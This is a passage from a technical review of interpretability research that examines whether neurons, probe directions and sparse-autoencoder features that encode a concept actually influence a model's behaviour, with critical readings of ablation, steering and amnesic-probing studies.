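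Part of the positive relation comes from inactive neurons. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. Inactive neurons have no information and no influence, so this result would be expected with any sensible score. It is little evidence that more informative neurons matter more among the active ones.

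The relation was very weak in networks of sigmoid neurons, whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1. Amjad and colleagues do not explain why. Setting a sigmoid neuron to zero, a value it never takes naturally, might obscure the relation, but the relation was also missing in networks where they set the neuron to its average instead. The reason may be that sigmoid neurons never output exactly zero, so these networks lack the inactive neurons that make the relation easy to find in ReLU networks.

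Results were also inconclusive with batch normalisation. In CIFAR-10 networks trained by Amjad and colleagues, batch normalisation left more neurons active in the deeper layers and made them individually more informative. The researchers suggest that combining it with dropout makes these neurons more redundant, so the network can tolerate losing them whichever ones are removed.

Amjad and colleagues say that Simpson's paradox reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. This is plausible for MNIST, where Morcos and colleagues pooled the layers, but less convincing for CIFAR-10, where they also computed the correlation within each layer. They found most of the negative relation in early layers and none in later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which may explain more of the difference.

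### Selectivity and average activity

Class selectivity also doesn't measure how strongly a unit responds. A unit whose activity averages 0.01 on cats and 0 on everything else scores 1, and it would score the same if it averaged 10 on cats instead of 0.01. Setting the weaker unit to zero barely changes what the next layer receives, unless the unit's outgoing weights are very large.

In 2022, *Much Easier Said Than Done* ablated groups of units in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101) to test whether the units' activity affects how much damage their removal does. Linear probes rank highly selective units as the most important, but the paper found only a weak relation between the units probes picked out and those whose removal did damage. Selectivity and average activity together, including their interaction, predicted the damage better. The paper suggests that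 linear probes are useful for interpreting networks because the units they pick out partly overlap with the influential ones.

### Training networks to be less selective

All these experiments remove units from a network that learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos point out that this cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. A network might depend on its selective units, yet have done equally well if training had produced units that weren't selective. Or every solution to a task might need some selective units, but the network might have enough copies that removing one has no effect.

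They therefore changed the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the units, computed for each layer and then averaged over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective because it names the class. For networks trained with a penalty, the results were:

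| Network and data | Average selectivity | Accuracy compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.22 (normally 0.35) | 53.6%, up from 51.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 | No significant difference |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | No difference |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5 times | 0.5 points lower |
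| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | About 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward had a significant effect, and the largest cut accuracy to about 25%.

The networks could have satisfied the penalty by spreading each selective signal over several units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations were more selective than single units, as expected, but they also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. The networks may therefore still have relied on class-specific directions near the output.

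Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This conclusion concerns how information is arranged. The penalised networks still classified images correctly, so their layers must have carried class information even when single units had little selectivity. The experiment also does not rule out that ordinary networks use the selective units they learn. The bed detector in AlexNet affected bedroom recognition, even if another network could recognise bedrooms without one.

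The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses single neurons as a case study of researchers relying on intuition without enough evidence. A striking picture of what excites a neuron encourages them to assume, without testing, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task. The picture can even misrepresent the neuron. For example, the computed "ideal" image for a neuron that responds to random noise may be a plain grey square.

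### Selective neurons early in training

If networks can do without selective neurons, it is unclear why they learn them. To find out, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of ResNet-50's successive blocks of layers. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

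In the fully trained networks, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random in each of the first three blocks, but more damage in the last block. The result for the last block makes sense because its layers are close to the output, which has to distinguish the classes.

Ranadive and colleagues repeated the ablations at different points in training. In the first and third blocks, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the effect of removing random units changed little. Even in the early epochs, though, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones.

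Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three blocks, with $\alpha$ set to −20. Networks trained with the penalty from the start finished with clearly lower accuracy, while those where it began after one to five epochs did almost as well as normal networks. They conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers are a remnant of the first epoch, when the network needs them to learn. They suggest that the whole network is close to linear during that epoch, so later layers can pass on class signals that appear in early ones.

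The timing effect is clear, but its explanation is less certain. With $\alpha$ at −1, the penalty made little difference whenever it started, so the networks could tolerate mild suppression even in the first epoch. A penalty 20 times as strong may disrupt early learning in ways other than removing selective units. When Ranadive and colleagues switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the networks recovered, but this took 20 or more epochs.

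### Grammar in multilingual models

Early research on language models was also inconsistent. Leavitt and Morcos cite two 2019 studies. In one, ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. In the other, ablating a well-known "sentiment neuron" had unclear effects.

In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov tested three neuron rankings on two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R. By "neurons" they meant the 768 numbers that represent a word in a given layer. The rankings came from a linear probe, a Gaussian probe (which assumes bell-curve distributions), and the difference in class means. When probes were limited to a few neurons, the Gaussian ranking gave the best accuracy. The linear ranking was better for larger sets, and the difference in means usually gave lower accuracy than both.

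To find out which neurons the model used, they changed the top-ranked ones and looked at the words it then predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French, for which they had software to analyse the predicted words. They counted a change as successful if the model predicted a form of the same word with the tested property altered, as when "makes" becomes "made" in a test of tense. "Make" would count as a failure because it is still in the present tense, and "prepared" because it is a different word.

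Ablation rarely changed M-BERT's predictions in a useful way. Zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200–300 in layers 7 and 12, usually didn't affect them. After 600–700 neurons were zeroed, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons first worked better than starting with the highest-ranked.

They therefore tried shifting the neurons towards another value of the property:

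$$h_j \;\rightarrow\; h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's activity, $q_j(z)$ is its average for the current value, such as masculine, and $q_j(z')$ is its average for the desired value, such as feminine. The factor $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Shifting 50 neurons in layer 2, chosen by the difference in means, changed the gender and nothing else in 37% of Spanish predictions, while setting the same neurons to zero did so in none.

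The difference in means was also the most effective ranking overall, and the Gaussian ranking usually the least effective. In layer 2 of M-BERT, the share of successful changes levelled off at these points:

| Property | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% with 60 neurons | 26% with 150 | 38% with 30 |
| Spanish number | 28% with 110 | 19% with 100 | 35% with 60 |
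| Spanish gender | 29% with 50 | 25% with 80 | 37% with 50 |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. The shifts show this overlap, since for all three rankings the top neurons changed the output much more than random ones, while the bottom neurons had no effect.

However, this test favours the difference in means. The intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the gap between its two averages, and ranking by difference in means selects the neurons with the largest gaps. These neurons are therefore shifted furthest, whether or not the model is especially sensitive to them. They also caused more unwanted changes. Shifting the 50 neurons selected for Spanish gender made 49% of predictions wrong, including the 37% that changed only in gender.

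Zeroing and shifting also test different things. After 50 neurons are set to zero, the other 718 may still encode the word's gender. Shifting adds evidence for the opposite gender, possibly enough to outweigh the evidence in the other neurons. The top neurons were shifted by up to eight times the normal difference between masculine and feminine words. The 37% result therefore shows that they can control gender in the output, but not how much M-BERT normally depends on them.

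### Programming languages in Llama

Current language models have far more neurons, so researchers often use activation statistics to choose which ones to test. A common method is Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), which *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses to find neurons specific to one language. For each neuron, it takes the frequency of activation in each language and rescales these frequencies to add up to 1. It then computes their entropy:

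$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the rescaled frequency for language $k$. The entropy is zero if the neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all of them. Researchers keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, after discarding those that are rarely active in any language.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tested this method on Llama-3.1-8B with five programming languages. They compared it with a score that also takes the model's sensitivity into account:

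$$\text{PLS} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|a| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\right|\,\right]$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activity and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on code in a given language. They kept high-scoring neurons whose score for one language was at least 1.5 times their score for any other. They then set each language's neurons to zero and measured the share of programming problems that the model solved in at least one of three attempts. The table shows the relative change in this success rate for the language whose neurons they set to zero.

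| Language | Chosen by LAPE | Chosen by PLS | Random, same number as PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | −3.6% (2,549 neurons) | −85.9% (2,290) | −34.6% |
| Java | +4.3% (1,693) | −44.4% (1,008) | +3.7% |
| Python | −7.7% (2,752) | −82.9% (4,656) | −18.4% |
| Go | −2.6% (1,260) | −87.7% (315) | −5.3% |
| JavaScript | +15.2% (1,994) | −43.3% (1,148) | −1.5% |

The number of neurons ablated does not explain the difference. For Go, PLS chose a quarter as many neurons as LAPE, but ablating them did over 30 times the damage. Ablating the neurons LAPE chose for C++ did much less damage than ablating a slightly smaller random group. Ablating those it chose for Python hurt performance on JavaScript (−36.4%) more than on Python.

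Yin and colleagues conclude that purely correlational scores are not enough for this task. Their alternative is partly causal, because it in effect uses gradients to estimate the damage from zero ablation. The experiment confirms that ablating the neurons chosen this way does damage. It shows that a causal estimate can succeed where LAPE fails, but not that every measure of informativeness would fail.

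Programming languages are also an unusually hard case for LAPE. Yin and colleagues point out that the languages share constructs such as "for" and "while", operators, and variable names, so entropy can misclassify the neurons that handle them. A neuron that is active in all five languages may still be essential for Go.

### Chinese and English in 17 models

Activation statistics did better with natural languages. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by activity multiplied by gradient, set the top fraction to zero, and measured the increase in loss on 44 new sentences in each language. Removing Chinese neurons raised loss significantly more on Chinese than on English in all 17 models, but removing English neurons raised loss significantly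 more on English in only five.

They then ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the two languages, without using gradients, and repeated the test on nine models. Ablating the Chinese neurons had a significant effect specific to Chinese in seven models, and ablating the English neurons had a significant effect specific to English in seven. By these counts, the asymmetry between the languages disappears, though Wu and colleagues say it "flips". Ablation finds some language-specific neurons in most models with either ranking, but English appears to have them as reliably as Chinese only when neurons are ranked by activation difference.

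Wu and colleagues also found that selectivity can look stronger than it is. In a representative model, the neurons most selective for a concept separated it from other text by about six standard deviations on the data used to choose them, but only about two on new data. On the new data, the neurons separated some real concepts less well than made-up ones. Clamping one of the most selective neurons to a fixed activation degraded the model's output without making the model write about the concept.

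### Controls with random neurons

Other recent studies have found that neurons tied to a concept have much more influence than random ones. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons associated with grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the model's 458,752 neurons. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6%. The chosen neurons therefore matter for grammar, but they may also matter for other things, since the test measured only changes in grammatical category.

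*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence of specificity. Zeroing the neurons associated with a culture made the model worse at predicting text about that culture but had little effect on its predictions of text about other cultures. Zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. Neurons tied to a culture but not to a language accounted for about 76% of the decline in prediction.

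The difference between the effects of ablating selective neurons and other neurons may be smaller in larger models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked at neurons that respond differently to different senses of a word, such as "match" or "light", and replaced their activity with its average. In models of up to 345 million parameters, this changed the predictions 3–5 times as much as ablating random neurons or neurons that did not distinguish the senses. At 12–13 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.2–2.1.

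The changes were tiny in absolute terms because each group had only about 50 neurons out of thousands, but in GPT-2 they were specific to the word sense. Across 53 words, ablating the neurons for one sense in every layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 0.55 on sentences using that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences using the other sense.

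## Directions and features that reveal a concept and those that steer it

When Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons in two multilingual models, the ranking that worked best for probes limited to a few neurons was usually the least effective for changing the output. The same problem arises with directions, which combine many neurons and can serve either as probes or as steering vectors, which researchers add to the model's activations. Researchers often find a direction for probing and reuse it for steering, although the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering it.

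### Two neurons with shared noise

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its inputs fall into two equally common classes. Neuron 1 averages 0.5 on one class and −0.5 on the other, while neuron 2 averages 0 on both. Within each class, each neuron's activity is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the two neurons' activities have a correlation of 0.8.

Neuron 2 alone says nothing about the class, and neuron 1 alone identifies it 69% of the time. A probe that reads both can do better, because neuron 2 reveals how much of neuron 1's activity is noise. To find the best weights $w$, one multiplies the difference in class means, $\Delta\mu$, by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

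$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The probe computes $x_1 - 0.8x_2$. The class averages of this value are still 1 apart, but its variance within each class is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The standard deviation of the noise therefore falls from 1 to 0.6, and accuracy rises to 80%.

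Now suppose a researcher pushes the activity by a step of length 1. A step along the mean difference raises neuron 1 by 1. A step along the probe direction raises neuron 1 by 0.78 and lowers neuron 2 by 0.62. The effect depends on what later layers compute from the two neurons:

| Later layers compute | Effect of a step along the probe direction | Effect of a step along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
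| $x_1$ | 0.78 | 1 |
| $x_1 - 0.8x_2$ | 1.28 | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.16 | 1 |
| $x_1 + 2x_2$ | −0.47 | 1 |

The probe direction is the better choice only in the second row, where later layers cancel the noise the same way the probe does. In the last row, it pushes the output the wrong way. The mean difference is safer when we don't know what later layers compute, because adding it changes any weighted sum they use by exactly as much as that sum differs between the two classes on average.

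The step along the probe direction also produces more unusual activity, because it moves apart two neurons that normally move together. This step is 2.1 standard deviations of the ordinary variation along its direction, compared with 1 for the step along the mean difference.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face this problem when they read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine one channel that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both channels weights of equal size, although only the first contains the brain signal. In another of their examples, the channel with no information gets twice the weight of the informative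 one.

Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weights a filter, and the direction along which the signal shows up in the data a pattern. One can convert a filter into its pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. In the two-neuron example, the gap between the classes raises neuron 1's overall variance to 1.25, so

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.61\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

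The result points along neuron 1, like the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights might cut the wrong tissue. Using the pattern instead avoids that mistake, but the pattern still comes from recordings alone, so it doesn't show whether other regions use the signal.

Marks and Tegmark tried both the plain mean difference and a truth direction adjusted for covariance. They found that the mean difference could steer better than a trained probe's direction. Park and colleagues (2024) proposed a general link between measuring a concept and intervening on it, using what they call a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. Any inner product other than the ordinary one gives a matrix that converts a steering direction into a matching probe, as $\Sigma^{-1}$ does in the two-neuron example. The probe and the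 steering direction can therefore belong to the same concept but point different ways in the model's ordinary coordinates.

### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart the two directions are in practice. Instead of comparing only the two extremes, they tested a range of directions between them:

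$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction fully accounts for the noise, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the mean difference. For the two neurons, the weights are $(1,\,-0.8/(1+\lambda))$. Sadeghi and Becker measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average noise variance per dimension.

The experiments covered truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews, in versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Stronger steering changes more than the intended concept, so the experiments compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated sentences.

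In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$ (up to $3\tau$ in two of them), with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. Repeating the test at ten depths gave a higher best $\lambda$ for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth. For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did.

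The sentiment result initially looked weaker, because the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference. But the probe had read long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiments with matching texts:

| Concept and model | Steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$, as a share of the mean difference's | The same with matching texts |
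|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With matching texts, the probe direction was clearly worse for sentiment in every model. The exception was truthfulness in Gemma, where removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the mean difference itself by two-thirds. Even there, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the mean difference.

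Most of this can be explained by assuming that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker used this assumption and the measured side effects to predict how steering would vary along the range, and their predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 or better in all six cases. For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the predicted effect sizes were also fairly close to the measured ones. In Gemma, the probe direction had about twice the predicted effect, so the mean difference in that model includes a large part that has no steering effect.

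The direction that makes the best probe can also steer well. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards admitting that they did not know an answer, and in Qwen and Gemma the probe direction increased these admissions about as much as the mean difference did. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared the two directions on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. The probe direction succeeded more often than the mean difference at changing sentiment (48% against 45%) and reducing toxic text (71% against 68%). On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the mean difference was better at reducing toxic text (71% against 63%), and the probe direction barely improved on no steering.

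Combining probes may also improve steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. Adding the average of four probe directions, each trained on a different conflict, raised the paper's success score to 0.530. No single probe accounted for the gain, so averaging may have cancelled what was specific to each conflict. The "IID mass-mean" direction, named after Marks and Tegmark's covariance-adjusted version, reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. In one setting, a single probe trained on all the conflicts scored 0.276, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

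For some variables, no direction seems to work for steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven attempts to make a model answer correctly more often, using different directions or trained adjustments, including the probe's weights and the mean difference. These changed the outputs but did not consistently improve success on new questions. The tests were small, and one used only 12 tasks. A probe for correctness may also be detecting how hard the question is, and changing the model's internal estimate of difficulty would not give it an answer it lacks.

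### Deleting what a probe can read

Deleting a concept is a more direct way than steering to test whether the model normally uses it, but the choice of direction matters here too. If a researcher removes the probe direction from the two-neuron layer, a new probe can still identify the class 59% of the time. Removing neuron 1, the mean-difference direction, leaves only neuron 2 and reduces accuracy to 50%.

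Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already dealt with the leftover information in *Amnesic Probing* by removing directions repeatedly. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, and removed the directions it used. They then trained another probe on the remaining activity, and continued until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

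In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it normally predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its final layer has 768 dimensions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
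| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could find where phrases start and end in BERT, but its predictions didn't get worse when Elazar and colleagues deleted this information. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions. In a separate test where BERT had to guess hidden words, deleting part-of-speech information mostly reduced accuracy on function words. Accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" fell from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns fell from 43% to 34%.

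Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance across the six properties (0.085). This result depends heavily on how one compares the properties. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would score 86%. If one ranks the properties by how far each probe beats that guess, the correlation with lost word accuracy is 0.77. If one also subtracts the damage from random removal, the correlation is 0.52. The second correction matters most for grammatical relations, where deletion removed nearly the whole layer and random removal did almost as much damage. Six properties are too few to establish any of these correlations.

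The phrase-boundary result is therefore better evidence than the correlation. It shows that a layer can contain decodable information that the model doesn't use from that layer onward. The model may have used it earlier. When BERT had to predict hidden words, deleting information about phrase boundaries hurt its predictions most around layers 5–7. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only in the last layers.

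A model that seems not to need a deleted property may still be using what remains of it, because deletion can be incomplete. Elazar and colleagues removed only information that linear probes could find, and later layers sometimes recovered it. Canby and colleagues later found this kind of deletion especially incomplete.

### Probe scores and grammatical ability

A probe's score could still be a rough sign of what a model can do. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical, and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability.

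Models whose syntax trees were easier for a probe to recover were not reliably better at grammar. For the most common kind of probe, a tree score 10 points higher was associated with grammatical accuracy 1.3 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tree score explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models. For another kind of probe, the relation was zero to three decimal places.

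Agarwal and colleagues also examined 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Two of the three probes predicted performance on one of them, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. None predicted subject-verb agreement, which should depend directly on the tree. They also trained a control probe to recover similarities in word meaning, with no information about grammar. It too correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests, so they consider the single positive result probably spurious.

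They then used the probe to check individual sentences for the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success or failure at finding this link matched the model's success or failure at choosing the right sentence in only 40–60% of cases, which is about chance.

These results show that a tree probe is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar. Agarwal and colleagues did not change the models' activations, however, so the models may still use the trees. Two models might use equally readable trees and still differ in grammatical ability if, for example, one has learned more about irregular verbs.

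### Steering Pythia along the probe direction

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) intervened on models and followed them through training. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. Xun used six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages each, for 48 combinations, and tested them on four families of simple tasks in which the model had to give a designated answer.

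At every model size, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.99) by the first stage tested, 1,000 training steps. Xun then added the probe direction to the activity and measured the change in the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest other logit. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect was indistinguishable from that of adding random directions. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, adding the probe direction made the right answer less likely. It helped in only one, the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by the next stage. By chance alone, about two of the 48 combinations should fall outside the range Xun used.

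The study's explanation is that the model's activity encodes the variable more strongly as training proceeds, while the layers that produce the output use it less and less. The push may have had no detectable effect for other reasons.

The push may have been too small. It had length 1, and its largest effect anywhere was 0.016 logits. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a typical random push of the same length changed the gap by 0.033, so pushes of this size have little effect in any direction. However, Xun reports that the effect stayed flat across all strengths tested.

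The direction may also have been a poor one for steering. Xun tested only the probe direction, which Sadeghi and Becker found to be much weaker than the mean difference for truthfulness in two of their three models. In four of Xun's early results, the push moved the output the wrong way, but this can happen even when later layers use the information, as the last row of the two-neuron table shows.

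Xun's evidence that the output layers "increasingly" ignore the variable is weak. The evidence is a ratio, the effect of the push divided by the typical size of the activity along the probe direction. In the 12-billion-parameter model, that size grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training while the length of the push stayed the same, so the ratio would have shrunk even if the output had stayed just as sensitive to the push.

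In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that Pythia's predictions often depend on the directions that probes use. They trained probes for 12 linguistic properties, such as part of speech, on the 410-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models. They then measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along the probes' directions and along those of control probes trained on random labels. After the first few dozen training steps, the error was more sensitive to changes along the real probes' directions in about 90% of measurements on the 1-billion-parameter model.

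Both findings can be true because the two studies used different variables and averaged their measurements differently. Wang and colleagues squared the sensitivities before averaging, so a change that helps on some inputs and hurts on others still counts. Xun averaged the effects with their signs, so the opposing effects of such a change would cancel.

The Pythia result therefore shows that a nearly perfect probe can supply a useless steering direction, but it does not show that the models do not use the information. One could test whether they use it by adding the mean difference at the same places, or by patching in the whole activity from an input that has the opposite value. If the full patch changed the answer, the steering would have failed because of the probe direction; if it did not, the model would not be using the information at that place and stage.

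### Features that detect and features that write

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to this problem, because each feature has separate directions for reading and writing. The activation of feature $j$ is

$$a_j = \sigma(e_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $e_j$ is the reading direction and $f_j$ is the writing direction, which the autoencoder uses to reconstruct the model's activity. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, $e_j$ works like a filter and $f_j$ like a pattern. But an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activity, not to predict what later layers do with it, so a feature that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering the model towards it.

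Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two abilities separately. They first multiplied each feature's writing direction by the weights that turn the residual stream into logits, a technique known as the logit lens, and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. They then computed two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which also appear on its list.
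- The output score measures how much the feature promotes the tokens on its list. Arad and colleagues ran the model on the neutral text "In my experience," and amplified the feature strongly. They took the best-ranked token on the list and multiplied its probability by a factor that is close to 1 for high ranks and falls towards 0 for low ones. The score is the increase in this product over the unmodified run.

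Among 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering did not make the model write about anything primary, and strong steering made it repeat the word "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 made the word "hair" more likely and had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

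The "hair" feature could still be informative, even though its input score was zero. It might be active on words that often come before "hair", such as "blonde", and so help to predict the next word. The input score would miss this because it counts only cases where a feature detects the same words that it promotes. It would also miss a feature for an abstract concept, such as deception, that has no characteristic words. So the result shows that features which detect a word are rarely the ones that make the model say it, but it is weaker evidence about informativeness in general.

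When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens per generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen features made no difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, gives a more independent test. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction, and the final score combines the three. SAE features had done badly on it. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with and without filtering by output score:

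| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference, as AxBench reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 (a learned direction), as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

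Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that AxBench reported. But when they repeated the test themselves, they got much higher scores even without filtering, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with those scores, filtering gave an improvement of 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Their comparison with other methods has the same problem, because they took those methods' scores from AxBench without repeating the tests.

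Filtering out features also removes concepts from the evaluation, because each feature in the benchmark belongs to one concept. The other methods' scores cover all concepts. A researcher can use the output score to identify features that are likely to steer, but not to find a better feature for a concept whose own feature fails. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept still worked about twice as well as the best SAE result.

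### Choosing SAE features by statistics

Arad and colleagues conclude that a feature's activity on inputs poorly predicts whether the feature will steer. Liu and colleagues' results support a more limited conclusion. They recorded the activity of SAE features on examples of wanted and unwanted output, ranked the features by how well their activity separated the two, and steered with many of the top features at once. They compared four published ranking methods. The table gives the share of successful outputs for Gemma-2-2B, then for Llama-2-7B.

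| Features chosen by | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41%, 38% | 39%, 38% | 63%, 63% |
| Difference in mean activity | 58%, 68% | 47%, 60% | 74%, 81% |
| Difference in how often they are active | 59%, 69% | 48%, 47% | 73%, 73% |
| Both differences | 59%, 70% | 50%, 45% | 74%, 72% |
| Mutual information with the behaviour | 60%, 70% | 44%, 66% | 71%, 77% |

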